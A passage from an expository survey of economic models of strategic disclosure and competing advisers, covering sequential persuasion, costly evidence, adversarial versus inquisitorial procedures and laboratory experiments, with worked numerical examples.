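Suppose the contractor proves that consideration 1 favours the wall, and the official replies by proving that 3 counts against it. Each has proved one point, but the official would have used 2 if he could, so the minister infers that 2 also favours the wall, and she builds. She has learned about three considerations from two arguments. The rule makes her build wrongly when only 1 and 2 favour the wall or only 3 and 4 do, and refuse wrongly when only 1, 3 and 5 do.

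If the two spoke at once, the official couldn't fit his reply to the contractor's argument, so a poor reply would tell her less.

### Promising when to stop

Sometimes the advisers share one file and decide only how much of it to show. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) gives an example with five levels of disclosure, where 5 is everything. Either adviser can raise the level, but neither can lower it. One adviser, Dora, ranks the levels 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 from best to worst. The other, Evan, ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4.

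If they disclose at once, somebody always wants to go further. Dora would raise 1 to 2, Evan would raise 2 to 3, Dora would raise 3 to 4, and Evan would raise 4 to 5. In turn, they can avoid this:

| Procedure | Final level |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 5 |
| Dora, then Evan | 1 |
| Evan, then Dora | 2 |
| Dora, then Evan only if Dora stops below 4 | 4 |
| Dora, then Evan, then Dora again unless Evan stops at 3 | 5 |

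When Dora opens, she stops at 1 because Evan would answer 2 with 3, her least favourite. Under the last procedure, the same fear leads her to disclose more. Evan knows that if he stops at 3, Dora won't get another turn, so he goes to 3 whenever she has opened with 3 or less. Dora would rather have 5 than 3, so she opens with at least 4, and the file ends up fully open.

Going back to Dora helps only because the decision-maker can promise not to do so if Evan stops at 3. That promise is hard to keep, because if Evan did stop at 3, the decision-maker would be better off asking Dora again, and Dora would raise the level to 4. If Evan expects the decision-maker to break the promise, the procedure fails.

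Hu and Sobel prove that, leaving aside ties in the advisers' preferences, some procedure of this kind always matches the most plausible outcome of simultaneous disclosure, and none beats it. But simultaneous disclosure doesn't guarantee much either, because full disclosure is the equilibrium that the advisers like least. When Hu and Sobel repeatedly rule out strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, only the advisers' favourite equilibrium is left. For Dora and Evan that is full disclosure, but if both had liked level 2 best, they would have stopped there.

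### Who has to fix his plan first

An adviser may have to settle the design of his test long before he reports, so the agenda can involve two orders, one for committing to designs and one for reporting. Su and Subramanian (2022), in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, describe a company deciding whether to use a patent and which manufacturing process to adopt. A university lab that wants the patent used runs simulations, and then a factory that wants the advanced process runs trials, which can depend on the lab's results. Each knows only part of what the company needs to know, and both must submit their plans beforehand.

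If the lab submits first, it can design simulations that often exaggerate the case for the patent, and the factory will go along because that is then its best option. If the factory submits first, it can commit to trials that will be unhelpful to the lab after a favourable simulation, so the lab has to exaggerate less. Su and Subramanian show that the order of submission changes the payoffs if the two advisers would gladly work together in some states and the one who reports second can make a credible threat of this kind. Which order is better for the company depends on what each party wants.

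### Setting the agenda

These results recommend different procedures for different kinds of advice:

| What the advisers offer | What to do |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk, both leaning the same way | Take separate reports. If the meeting has to be public, hear only the milder adviser. |
| Cheap talk, leaning opposite ways | If they speak in turn, let the milder one reply, then allow a rebuttal. |
| Tests of any size, with public results | Have both commit at once. Otherwise, put any new adviser at the front of the queue. |
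| Short arguments that they can prove | Let one reply to the other, and say beforehand which replies will count. |
| A shared file | Ask for disclosure at once, or announce a stopping rule and keep to it. |
| Tests by advisers who each know a different part | Decide who submits his plan first separately from who reports first. |

Most of this advice requires the person setting the agenda to know roughly what the advisers want. Otherwise, she can't tell which adviser is milder or where a stopping rule should apply.

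If she can choose the panel as well as the order, she may be able to avoid the problem that arises when advisers run tests. Li and Norman show that she learns everything if, for each doubt she might be left with, at least one adviser would rather she knew the truth. This holds for any order, and even if all the advisers move at once. She only needs to check the beliefs at which she would be torn between two or more actions. The judge has only one such belief, a 0.5 chance of guilt, and whichever verdict she would give there, the losing lawyer would rather she knew the truth.

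## When an extra adviser makes the others say less

Even if the losing lawyer wants the judge to know the truth, he may not prove it to her, because doing so can be expensive and can reveal private information to competitors. He may have to pay experts and sort through thousands of documents. Hiding evidence can be expensive too. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which the US road safety agency fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

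In their model, a second adviser makes the first show more evidence if hiding it is costly, but less if showing it is costly. In the latter case, the decision-maker can end up worse informed than with one adviser, even if the two advisers want opposite things.

### What one adviser shows

Suppose a regulator thinks a new drug has a 50% chance of working. Its inventor wants her estimate to be as high as possible. There is a 50% chance that he has a study. If he does, the study on its own would justify a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. He can show or hide the study but can't alter it, and if he has none, he can't prove that.

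The inventor shows any study that supports a probability above some threshold *t*. The regulator's belief after silence is a weighted average, as it was for the unlabelled apple boxes. There is a chance of ½ that he has no study, which would leave her at ½, and a chance of *t*/2 that he is hiding one, which would support *t*/2 on average:

(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*))

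He is indifferent between showing and hiding a study exactly at the threshold, so *t* minus the cost of showing must equal her belief after silence. The cost is in the same units as her belief, so a cost of 0.1 matters as much to him as a change of 0.1 in her probability. If showing and hiding both have a cost, only the difference between the two costs matters.

| | Inventor shows studies above | Regulator's belief after silence |
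|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.418 |

When neither showing nor hiding is costly, an inventor at the threshold holds the same belief as a regulator who sees him stay silent. When showing is costly, he believes 0.518, but his silence leaves her at 0.418. She is too pessimistic by his standards, and he accepts that to save the cost. When hiding is costly, he believes 0.318 and his silence again leaves her at 0.418, which is too optimistic by his standards.

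### What he expects a rival's evidence to do

Now suppose a rival inventor, who wants the regulator to think the drug doesn't work, may have a separate study. The first inventor has to predict how the rival's evidence will affect the regulator in order to decide what to show.

In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a result they call "information validates the prior". If two people disagree about how likely something is, but agree about how to interpret new evidence, each expects the evidence to bring the other's view closer to their own. The more informative the evidence, the closer each expects the other to come.

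For example, say the inventor believes 0.75, the regulator believes 0.25, and a test that is right 75% of the time is about to report. A good result would move her to 0.5 and a bad one to 0.1. She expects a good result 37.5% of the time, so on average she expects to stay at 0.25. He expects one 62.5% of the time, so he thinks she will end up at

0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.35

He expects the test to close a fifth of the gap between them. He would expect a perfect test to close the whole gap, because he thinks there is a 75% chance that she would end up at 1 and a 25% chance that she would end up at 0.

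Now apply this to an inventor at his threshold. Suppose he expects the rival's evidence to close a share *K* of whatever gap his silence leaves. Showing his study leaves no gap but costs *c*. Hiding it leaves a gap that will shrink, on average, to (1 − *K*) times its original size. He is indifferent when

*t* − (belief after silence) = *c* / (1 − *K*)

Without a rival, the right-hand side was just *c*. A rival therefore has the same effect on the inventor as multiplying his cost by 1/(1 − *K*), and all three of the main results in the 2026 paper follow:

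- If there is no cost, there is nothing to multiply, and he shows exactly what he would have shown alone.
- If hiding is costly, he acts as if it were costlier still and shows more.
- If showing is costly, he acts as if it were costlier still and shows less.

In the example, suppose the rival also has a 50% chance of holding a study and faces the same cost. He closes about 9% of the gap:

| | Threshold alone | Threshold with an opposed rival |
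|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.308 |

An opponent's evidence makes the inventor more comfortable with silence, even though the rival will show only studies that count against the drug. The regulator knows this and treats the rival's silence as good news, so his message is still informative. An inventor who thinks the drug is better than she does therefore expects that message to help him on average. An ally with a study of his own would have a similar effect. The inventor isn't relying on someone who shares his aims to make the case for him, so choosing opponents doesn't solve the problem.

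Kartik and colleagues extend the results to any number of advisers, and to advisers whose biases the decision-maker doesn't know. The results also apply to evidence she collects herself. If showing evidence is costly, she may be better off promising not to run a cheap, weak test of her own, because her adviser will reveal less if he expects her to run it.

The results require the advisers' evidence to be independent once the state is fixed. If the advisers know the same things, an opponent can make an adviser say less even when showing evidence is free. In the earlier environmental regulation example, the highest level an industry expert will report falls from 0.586 to 0.5 when an environmental expert is added, though the minister still gains overall. The results also assume that each adviser values every increase in the decision-maker's belief equally. For some other preferences, the effects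 of the two kinds of cost are reversed.

### How an opponent can leave her worse off

In the example with a cost of 0.1, the regulator is still better off with the rival. Her expected squared error falls from 0.224 to about 0.20, because she gains a second source of evidence and the first inventor hides only slightly more. A rival is more likely to leave her worse off when many studies sit close to the threshold, because a small shift then leads the inventor to withhold all of them.

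Kartik and colleagues construct such a case. Suppose each inventor now has a study 80% of the time. Three studies in ten are conclusive. The rest are weak and point in the right direction 70% of the time, so a weak favourable study raises the regulator's belief from 0.5 to 0.7. Showing any study lowers the inventor's payoff by 0.36.

When he is the only adviser, the first inventor shows both conclusive and weak studies that favour the drug. He shows a weak study because doing so is worth 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34 to him, while silence would leave the regulator's estimate at only 0.307. Her expected squared error is 0.1864, compared with 0.25 if she heard nothing.

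Suppose the inventor now faces an opponent who shows only conclusive evidence that the drug fails. An inventor with a weak favourable study expects this extra evidence to raise the regulator's average belief after his silence from 0.307 to 0.341. That is slightly more than the 0.34 he gets by showing the study, so he hides it. Once the regulator realizes that he hides weak studies, she holds his silence against the drug less, and the average belief he can expect from staying silent rises to 0.464. The opponent reasons in the same way. In the only equilibrium, both show only conclusive studies. The regulator sees evidence 24% of the time instead of 40%, and her error rises to 0.19.

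The harm is small, about 2%, and the disclosure cost in the example is very high. But the same figures show that cutting the cost for both inventors can backfire:

| Cost of showing a study | Error with one inventor | Error with two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 0.36 | 0.186 | 0.190 |
| 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.145 |

When the cost of showing evidence is 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the rival shows nothing, because even conclusive evidence is too costly to show. The first inventor then has nobody to correct the regulator for him, so he shows his weak studies. If the cost falls to 0.36, the rival shows conclusive evidence again and the first inventor stops showing his weak studies. A cost of 0.20 is low enough that both inventors show weak studies as well as conclusive ones.

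The paper warns that having two sides in litigation or arbitration may bring out less when evidence is expensive to prepare, as it often is. Shin argued that two opposed parties can inform a judge better than a neutral investigator, but that argument assumed they could present their evidence for free.

### When both sides know the same fact

Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, also found that a judge may do better to hear only one of two opponents, but for a different reason. Both opponents know the exact state and either can prove it for a fee, so the second brings no new evidence.

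Suppose a customer is suing a firm for damages of up to £100,000. Most such claims are small, and the average is about £17,000. Proving the actual damages would cost either side £10,000. If neither side proves them, the judge awards her best guess.

If she hears both sides and neither proves anything, her best guess is £7,700. The firm won't spend £10,000 to reduce an award of £7,700, so it never proves anything. The customer proves the damages only when they exceed £17,700. In 62% of cases neither side proves anything, and these are the small claims that make up most of her work.

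If she refuses to hear the customer, the firm can no longer rely on silence. It proves any figure below £40,000, which covers 92% of cases, and she awards £50,000 in the rest. Her mean squared error falls by about two thirds. A wider range of figures goes unproved than before, but those figures seldom occur. Her greater accuracy costs the parties more, though, because one of them now spends £10,000 in 92% of cases rather than 38%.

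She would do even better if she could commit to awarding the full £100,000 whenever the firm was silent. The firm would then prove every figure below £90,000. But after silence she would want to award a little less, and if the firm expected that, it would stay silent a little more often. Without a binding promise, these adjustments would continue until she was back at £50,000.

Barring one side helps the judge only if she already has a good idea of the likely figure. When every figure is equally likely and both sides have the same costs, it gains her nothing. If likely figures cluster around the middle of the range, whether she does better with one side or both depends on how tight the cluster is and how much proof costs.

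Emons and Fluet also show that a better-informed opponent can make the judge's award less accurate. Suppose every figure is equally likely, the firm always knows the right one, and proof costs the firm £20,000 and the customer nothing. As the customer's chance of knowing the figure rises from zero to 94%, the judge's mean squared error rises from 0.0053 to 0.0133, with damages measured as a share of £100,000. The more likely the customer is to know, the more strongly the judge takes his silence as a sign that the damages are small. She therefore lowers her default award, which gives the firm less reason to prove anything. Her error starts to fall only when the customer is almost certain to know.

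### Lies that cost more the further they stray

The news sources in Sanesi and Vaccari's model, unlike the inventors and the firm, can make false claims, but larger lies cost them more.

Suppose a voter wants a flood wall only if its net benefit is positive. One newspaper wants the wall unless the net benefit is below −1, and printing a false figure lowers the paper's payoff by the square of the figure's distance from the truth. The voter's prior is a bell curve centred on zero. If this is her only newspaper, it prints 0.39 whenever the true net benefit is between −0.39 and 0.39. The average over that range is zero, so when she reads 0.39 she is just willing to support the wall, which is a mistake whenever the true net benefit is between −0.39 and 0.

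A very sceptical voter could avoid this mistake by supporting the wall only when the paper prints at least 1. If the true figure were zero, the paper's penalty for printing 1 would be 1² = 1, exactly what it gains from the wall, so it will lie that far only when the true figure is positive. Whenever the figure is positive, the paper will print 1 or more. She therefore always decides correctly, and a second newspaper could not improve her decisions.

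But this voter has to treat a report of 1 as proof that the wall is worth building and a report of 0.99 as evidence that it isn't. Sanesi and Vaccari rule out such beliefs with a selection rule under which a figure can't become more convincing than slightly lower ones just because the paper often prints it. This leaves only the least informative of the outcomes they consider, in which the paper prints 0.39.

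*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses what happens when a second newspaper opposes the wall just as strongly as the first supports it and faces the same penalty for lying. The newspapers could in theory always reveal the truth, but only if the voter's beliefs jumped in implausible ways. In the more plausible equilibrium, both print the truth when the figure is above 0.39 or below −0.39, because the penalty for a lie big enough to change her mind would outweigh the gain. Between those values, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their recommendations differ, she follows the newspaper with the more extreme figure.

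With these numbers, if the true figure is −0.2, she wrongly supports the wall 14% of the time, whereas with one newspaper she always did. If the true figure is 0.2, she wrongly opposes the wall 14% of the time, which she never did with one newspaper. The gain is larger than the loss, and Sanesi and Vaccari prove that this is always true when the two sources mirror each other.

When they don't, she still gains if the newcomer has enough to lose by lying, because he then rarely lies and can expose the first source's lies by printing the truth. If he has little to lose by lying, the theorem doesn't guarantee that she gains, but it doesn't show that she is worse off either. Making him more biased isn't a substitute, because it could make her decisions better or worse overall.

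Vaccari applies the same model to courts. Shin suspected that his result in favour of opposed parties might not hold if they could fake evidence. Vaccari confirms this by showing that the inquisitorial procedure can be better than the adversarial one when parties can misreport at a cost.

Outside evidence can reduce lying. Kartik and colleagues considered an adviser who can inflate his findings, at some loss to himself, while the decision-maker also gets information from elsewhere. The adviser expects that information to undo part of any false impression he creates. The better the information, the less he gains by lying, so he reveals more. But expecting evidence to correct the decision-maker also makes advisers less willing to disclose the truth when disclosure, rather than lying, is what carries a loss.

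### Better decisions can leave everyone worse off in total

The sources also have a stake in the wall. Sanesi and Vaccari give an example in which a lone source misleads the voter and the total payoff of all three parties still goes up. When the project's net benefit to her is zero, the source who favours it gains 0.8 and his opponent loses only 0.1. As the lone source, the supporter gets her to accept the project whenever its net benefit to her is between −0.1 and 0. She loses a little each time, but he gains much more.

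Compared with fully informed decisions, the extra projects add 0.0219 to the total payoff and his lies subtract 0.0186, leaving a net gain of 0.0033, or about 0.2%. An opponent who loses a lot by lying would bring her decisions close to the fully informed ones, which would eliminate that gain.

This is a reason to mislead her only if the source's gain is a real benefit to society, such as jobs for the people who build the project. Money he merely collects from someone else shouldn't count. The result also depends on how strongly the two sources feel. In the model behind this example, if the opponent cares at least as much as the supporter, and lying hurts him enough, adding him improves her decisions and raises the total payoff.

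### Getting the costs right first

An extra adviser strengthens whatever incentive the existing advisers already have, so they disclose more if they lose by hiding evidence and less if they lose by showing it. Anyone building a panel should therefore make sure, before adding advisers, that they lose by hiding evidence or lying and lose little by showing evidence.

In Kartik and colleagues' model, a penalty for hiding a study can cancel the cost of presenting one. If presenting a study costs the inventor 0.1, an expected penalty of 0.1 for hiding it brings his threshold back to 0.414, and adding a rival then doesn't change the threshold. If the regulator discovered one hidden study in twenty, a penalty of 2 would produce that expected penalty. Any larger penalty would make him show more when a rival joined.

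If she can only lower the cost of disclosure, a small reduction for every adviser may not help. Lowering it from 0.38 to 0.36 made her worse off, while lowering it to 0.20 cut her error by more than a fifth. Lowering one adviser's cost makes him disclose more, but it can make the others disclose less. If she can't lower the cost far enough, she may be better off with one adviser. This conclusion takes the evidence as given and ignores the cost of finding it.

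## Paying advisers to look for evidence

Advisers have to find evidence before they can show or hide it, and a decision-maker often can't see how hard they looked. When Shin compared two opponents with a neutral investigator, he took as given how often each would find something. In "Advocates" (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked what would make advisers search. They concluded that paying two people to argue opposite sides can be cheaper than paying one person to be fair.

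### Why a neutral investigator stops halfway

Suppose a minister can raise an old flood wall, lower it or leave it alone. There is a 50% chance that the river has risen enough to justify raising it and, independently, a 50% chance that the wall is drying out a marsh, which would justify lowering it. Each possibility needs its own search for evidence, which costs £3,000 of somebody's time. If the possibility is true, the search has a 50% chance of proving it, so each search has a 25% chance of success. If the minister sees evidence for only one side, she follows it. If she sees evidence for both or neither, she leaves the wall alone.

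The decision maker can't see whether an adviser has searched for evidence, so she can base their pay only on what she does to the wall. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy* and explain that decisions are easier to verify than information. We also assume that payments can't be negative and, for now, that nobody can hide evidence.

Suppose she promises a neutral investigator £16,000 if she changes the wall, in either direction. If he searches for one kind of evidence, he expects to earn £4,000 for £3,000 of work. If he searches for both and finds both, the second find cancels the first and he loses the reward. He finds exactly one kind 37.5% of the time, so he expects £6,000 for £6,000 of work. He therefore does only one search.

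She has to promise him £24,000 to get him to do both searches, and she then pays £9,000 on average for £6,000 of work. Suppose she instead hires two advocates and promises one £16,000 if the wall is raised and the other £16,000 if it is lowered. Each wins 18.75% of the time and earns £3,000 on average, which just covers the cost of his search. She gets the same evidence for £6,000 on average.

In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the smallest reward that works is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] for each advocate and *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)] for the investigator:

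| Chance that a search succeeds | Reward for each advocate | Average total paid to advocates | Reward for investigator | Average paid to investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £33,333 | £6,000 | £37,500 | £6,750 |
| 25% | £16,000 | £6,000 | £24,000 | £9,000 |
| 40% | £12,500 | £6,000 | £37,500 | £18,000 |
| 50% | £12,000 | £6,000 | none works | – |

So advocates save little when searches rarely succeed, because two finds then seldom collide.

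These figures favor the investigator because they assume he decides on both searches before he sees any results. If he can stop after the first, no contract of this kind makes him always do both. After finding evidence for raising the wall, he would do the second search only if he were paid more when the wall is left unchanged than when it is raised. But then finding evidence for raising it could only lose him money, so he wouldn't have looked for it.

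### Where advocates lose their advantage

If the minister could watch the work, she could pay one official £6,000 to do both searches. One adviser might also be enough if the truth comes out later and she can tie his pay to it. *Buying Opinions* (2022) shows that an adviser who doesn't mind risk and can pay when he loses will then do whatever research she wants for no more than the research costs him, even if she sees neither the research nor any proof.

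Hidden evidence is a bigger problem with advocates. An advocate who finds only what he was looking for has nothing to hide, but a real search can also turn up evidence against his side. Suppose the advocate for raising the wall finds proof in the river records that the wall is drying out the marsh. He'll keep it to himself, whereas a salaried official with no stake would hand it over. The opposing advocate will find such proof only half the time.

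The neutral investigator on a £24,000 reward is no better, though, because if he finds both kinds of evidence, he gains £24,000 by hiding one of them. So the possibility of hiding evidence favours a neutral investigator only if his pay doesn't depend on the decision, and then he needs another reason to search. Palumbo, in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, argues that opposed advocates also monitor each other, and that this limits manipulation better than penalties or a separate monitoring agency would. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that weighs each side's most favourable evidence with one that averages a neutral sample, and find that neither is always better.

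Advocates also become more expensive if they can see each other's results and keep searching. Suppose each can search twice. After one failure, the chance that a second search succeeds drops to one in six, because there may be nothing to find. Once his opponent has found something, an advocate can at best keep the wall as it is. Under Beniers and colleagues' formulas, the minister must pay him £18,000 for an unchanged wall and £36,000 for a win to keep him searching. Each advocate then makes £12,750 more than his searches cost him, largely because he is often paid for an unchanged wall that he did nothing to bring about.

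She can avoid most of this by having one advocate finish both his searches before the other starts. She sets the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found, and each makes only £1,500 more than his costs. Beniers and colleagues use this to explain why spending ministries usually make their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. But the decision takes twice as long.

An adviser who already cares about the wall may not need to be paid to search. A contractor who gains at least £12,000 from each step up, from lowered to unchanged and from unchanged to raised, will search without pay, because evidence he finds always moves the decision one step his way. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, and extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself.

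### How one adviser's search discourages another's

An advocate with no opponent would look for evidence if the reward were £12,000, but one with an opponent needs £16,000, because the opponent's evidence may cancel out his own. The minister can offer the higher reward, but a judge or a drug regulator usually can't, since the parties before her search at their own expense and for their own reasons.

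Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study advisers who choose how much to spend on unseen research and then show or hide what they find. Adding an adviser, whether ally or opponent, makes the others search less and can leave the decision-maker worse off. In the previous section, a rival discouraged disclosure when showing evidence was costly. Here showing evidence is free, and the harm comes earlier, when advisers decide how much to search.

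The regulator's prior is still 0.5, but finding evidence with probability *x* now costs the inventor 0.26*x*², in the same units as her estimate. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all evidence is conclusive and hiding it is free, so he shows proof that the drug works and hides proof that it doesn't.

When he is the only adviser, he searches hard enough to find evidence 80% of the time. The regulator expects this, so his silence lowers her estimate that the drug works to 0.17. If the drug works and he fails to prove it, he loses 0.83, so he has a reason to keep searching.

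If an opponent searches just as hard for proof that the invention fails, her estimate stays at 0.5 when neither adviser shows anything, because their silences cancel out. The inventor now loses only 0.5 by failing to find proof, so he cuts back until he finds evidence 48% of the time, and so does his opponent. If the second adviser is instead an ally with his own laboratory, each finds evidence only 42% of the time, because each free-rides on the hope that the other will find proof. Xu and Suen, two of the same economists, prove in an earlier model, *Investment in Concealable Information* (2012), that allies search less than opponents in equilibria where both advisers search equally hard.

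Whether the regulator gains from a second adviser depends on what searching costs:

| Cost of search | Chance that a lone adviser finds evidence | Her error with one adviser | With two opponents | With two allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26*x*² | 80% | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| 0.33*x*² | 50% | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| *x*² | 13% | 0.232 | 0.219 | 0.217 |

Her expected squared error is 0.25 if she hears nobody. In the first row, an opponent raises her error by more than half. Allies do slightly better than opponents despite searching less, because she learns more from their silence, as she did with the two industry experts.

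No single number of advisers is best. The 2017 paper describes a trade-off between having more advisers and having better-informed ones, and it can be steep. At a cost of 0.26*x*², ten advisers, five on each side, each find evidence about 20% of the time. The regulator's error is then 0.083, still slightly higher than with the lone inventor, and it takes twelve advisers to bring it lower.

A second adviser does the most harm when a lone adviser would have searched thoroughly. If research is so expensive that a lone adviser would do little, a second is worth having because his presence can reduce the first's effort only slightly. Xu and Suen find the same pattern when evidence is right 90% of the time, with one exception. A second adviser also helps when research is very cheap, because both advisers then search fully and provide two imperfect studies instead of one.

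These results, like those on disclosure costs, depend on each adviser valuing every increase in the regulator's estimate equally. The contractor with £12,000 at stake on each step searches just as hard with an opponent as without one, but he has nothing to hide and the minister draws no conclusion from his silence.

### Penalties for hiding can reduce searching

A penalty for hiding evidence was the safest way to get more of it from advisers who already had it. If they have to find the evidence first, the same penalty can discourage them from looking. Advisers search because they can show favorable results and hide unfavorable ones. If they had to show everything, they couldn't expect to gain from research, because on average it would leave the decision-maker's estimate where it was.

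Xu and Suen's formulas for a lone adviser, with evidence that is right 90% of the time and a search cost of *x*²/8, give these results:

| Penalty for hiding | Chance that he finds evidence | Share of bad results he hides | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | none | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 50% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 80% | 0.178 |

A higher penalty makes the adviser search less, but it also makes him hide more of what he finds. Because he searches less, the decision-maker thinks he probably found nothing, so she is less suspicious of his silence and he gains more by hiding evidence. Xu and Suen cite work showing that drug companies forced to publish their trial results may not run the trials. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that legal scholars have given too little attention to this kind of trade-off between using information well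 and giving people a reason to gather it.

The trade-off is easier to manage if the decision-maker can pay advisers for evidence as well as punish them for not providing it. *Brave New Data* (2026) designs contracts for a single agent who searches for hard evidence at her own cost. These contracts give her no reason to withhold what she finds.

### Telling a failed search from no search

Suppose a dam has a 50% chance of being cracked, and an inspection finds half of all cracks and never reports a false one. If an inspector looks and finds nothing, the chance of a crack falls to one in three, but it stays at 50% if he never looks. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) models this distinction by making both the decision to investigate and the result public.

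Seeing how hard an adviser searches can leave a decision-maker worse off if she can't pay him for what she sees. The inventor searched only because the regulator would assume he had and hold his silence against him. If she could see that he hadn't looked, she would have no reason to do so, and he wouldn't search at all. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, let an adviser choose what evidence to gather and pay to have it certified, and find that the decision-maker always prefers not to see him gather it.

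If she can pay for searching or require it, she should ask for records that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as trials registered before they begin, lists of the files opened, or raw readings from the dam. An adviser's record over many cases also helps show whether the adviser is searching. If a proper search succeeds one time in four, an adviser who searches properly in twenty cases has only a 0.3% chance of finding nothing in any of them.

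She can't learn from any of these whether he found something and hid it. To check, she could plant evidence for both sides where a proper search would find each item half the time. If she plants ten items, an adviser who is really looking has about one chance in a thousand of missing them all. If he reports the ones that help his side and none of the ones that hurt it, he is looking but hiding the evidence against his side.

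## How people behave when rivals advise them in experiments

In the models so far, advisers and decision-makers always make their best choices and can count on each other to do so. Experimenters have tested several of these models by paying students to play the parts. Rival advisers often revealed more information, but seldom everything they knew, and the extra information didn't always help the decision-maker.

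### Two opponents and a box of balls

Wu's model of two advisers who order tests one after the other predicts that if they are direct opponents, the first reveals everything and the second has nothing to add. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested this prediction with 197 students at the University of Arizona.

A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue. An adviser who wanted the decision-maker to guess red could choose a perfect test, no test, or a slanted test whose result was always red for a red ball and was also red a fifth of the time for a blue one. The decision-maker saw his choice of test and its result. In the version with one adviser, he earned $1 if she guessed red, and she earned 50 cents if she guessed correctly. He was in the prosecutor's position, with the same prior of 0.3 but fewer tests to choose from.

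When the slanted test reports red, the ball is red 68% of the time, so the decision-maker should believe it. A lone adviser then wins 44% of the time with the slanted test and 30% with the perfect one. In the other version, an opponent who wanted her to guess blue saw the first result and then chose his own test, which could be slanted the other way. If the opponent and the decision-maker both respond correctly, the first adviser wins only 24% of the time with the slanted test, so he should choose the perfect one.

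| | One adviser | Two opponents | Prediction for two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser chooses the perfect test | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| First adviser chooses the slanted test | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| First adviser chooses no test | 9% | 17% | 0% |
| Correct guesses if she used the results perfectly | 87.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Correct guesses she actually made | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The opponent closed almost two thirds of the gap to full revelation, but mostly not in the way Wu's model predicts. In the model, the entire gain comes from the first adviser, who chooses differently because he fears the opponent. In the laboratory, changes in the first adviser's choices accounted for only 27% of the gain, and the opponent's own tests supplied the rest. Some first advisers may have been confused, since they ran no test even though this could never help them. When Wu and Ye left out the people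 who did this often, the two each accounted for half of the gain.

The threat was weak because the opponent didn't always carry it out. When the first adviser's slanted test reported red, the opponent replied with his own slanted test, his best choice, only 56% of the time, and 14% of the time he ran no test. Because of this and the decision-maker's mistakes, first advisers earned about the same from the slanted test as from the perfect one, so they had little reason to change.

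Wu and Ye show that these choices fit fairly well with a model in which people make more mistakes when those mistakes reduce their payoffs less. The rise in perfect tests from 25% to 34% wasn't statistically significant in their 2021 analysis, although it is listed among the main findings in the version published in 2023. In both versions, they conclude that competition did not lead to full revelation.

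### Reading silence too kindly

With hard evidence, one adviser should be enough if the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything the adviser leaves out. Most people assume something less bad. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann observe that disclosure is generally incomplete in a growing number of experiments. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) likewise describes decision-makers as too optimistic about what advisers withhold. An early exception is a 1989 study by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, who ran auctions in which buyers eventually learned to assume the worst.

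A rival might help by making the other adviser disclose more or by making the decision-maker more suspicious of silence. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested both possibilities with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. Each adviser drew a number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, but couldn't misstate it. The decision-maker guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the adviser earned more for a high one.

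In the competitive version, two advisers each drew a number of their own. The decision-maker guessed both and named the adviser she preferred, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. In theory, advisers in both versions should show every number except 1. They actually showed:

| Number drawn | One adviser | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
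| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Rivalry gave advisers a reason to show their numbers. When only one of the two did, decision-makers nearly always preferred him.

Adding a rival adviser barely changed what decision-makers guessed when a number was hidden, even though the hidden numbers were lower on average. With one adviser, hidden numbers averaged 1.85 and guesses averaged 2.29. With two, hidden numbers averaged 1.62 and guesses 2.23, so the average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Silence led to guesses slightly above 2, which explains why so many advisers hid a 2. Decision-makers still earned more with rival advisers because they faced silence less often.

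Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that buyers' mistakes can cancel the benefit of competition. The details here come from a dissertation chapter Zhang wrote with Penczynski, which reports an earlier version of the study with 160 students in Mannheim. Each seller knew his product's value, which was between 200 and 1,000 points, and held ten noisy estimates of it. He could show the buyer any of these estimates but could not change them. The buyer then bid, under rules that rewarded her for bidding exactly what she thought the product was worth. In the competitive version, she chose one of four sellers before bidding.

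| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Amount by which the shown estimates overstated the value | 75 | 46 |
| Amount the buyer took off their average | 67 | 14 |
| Amount by which she overbid | 6 | 25 |
| Her average earnings per round | 40.5 | 42.7 |

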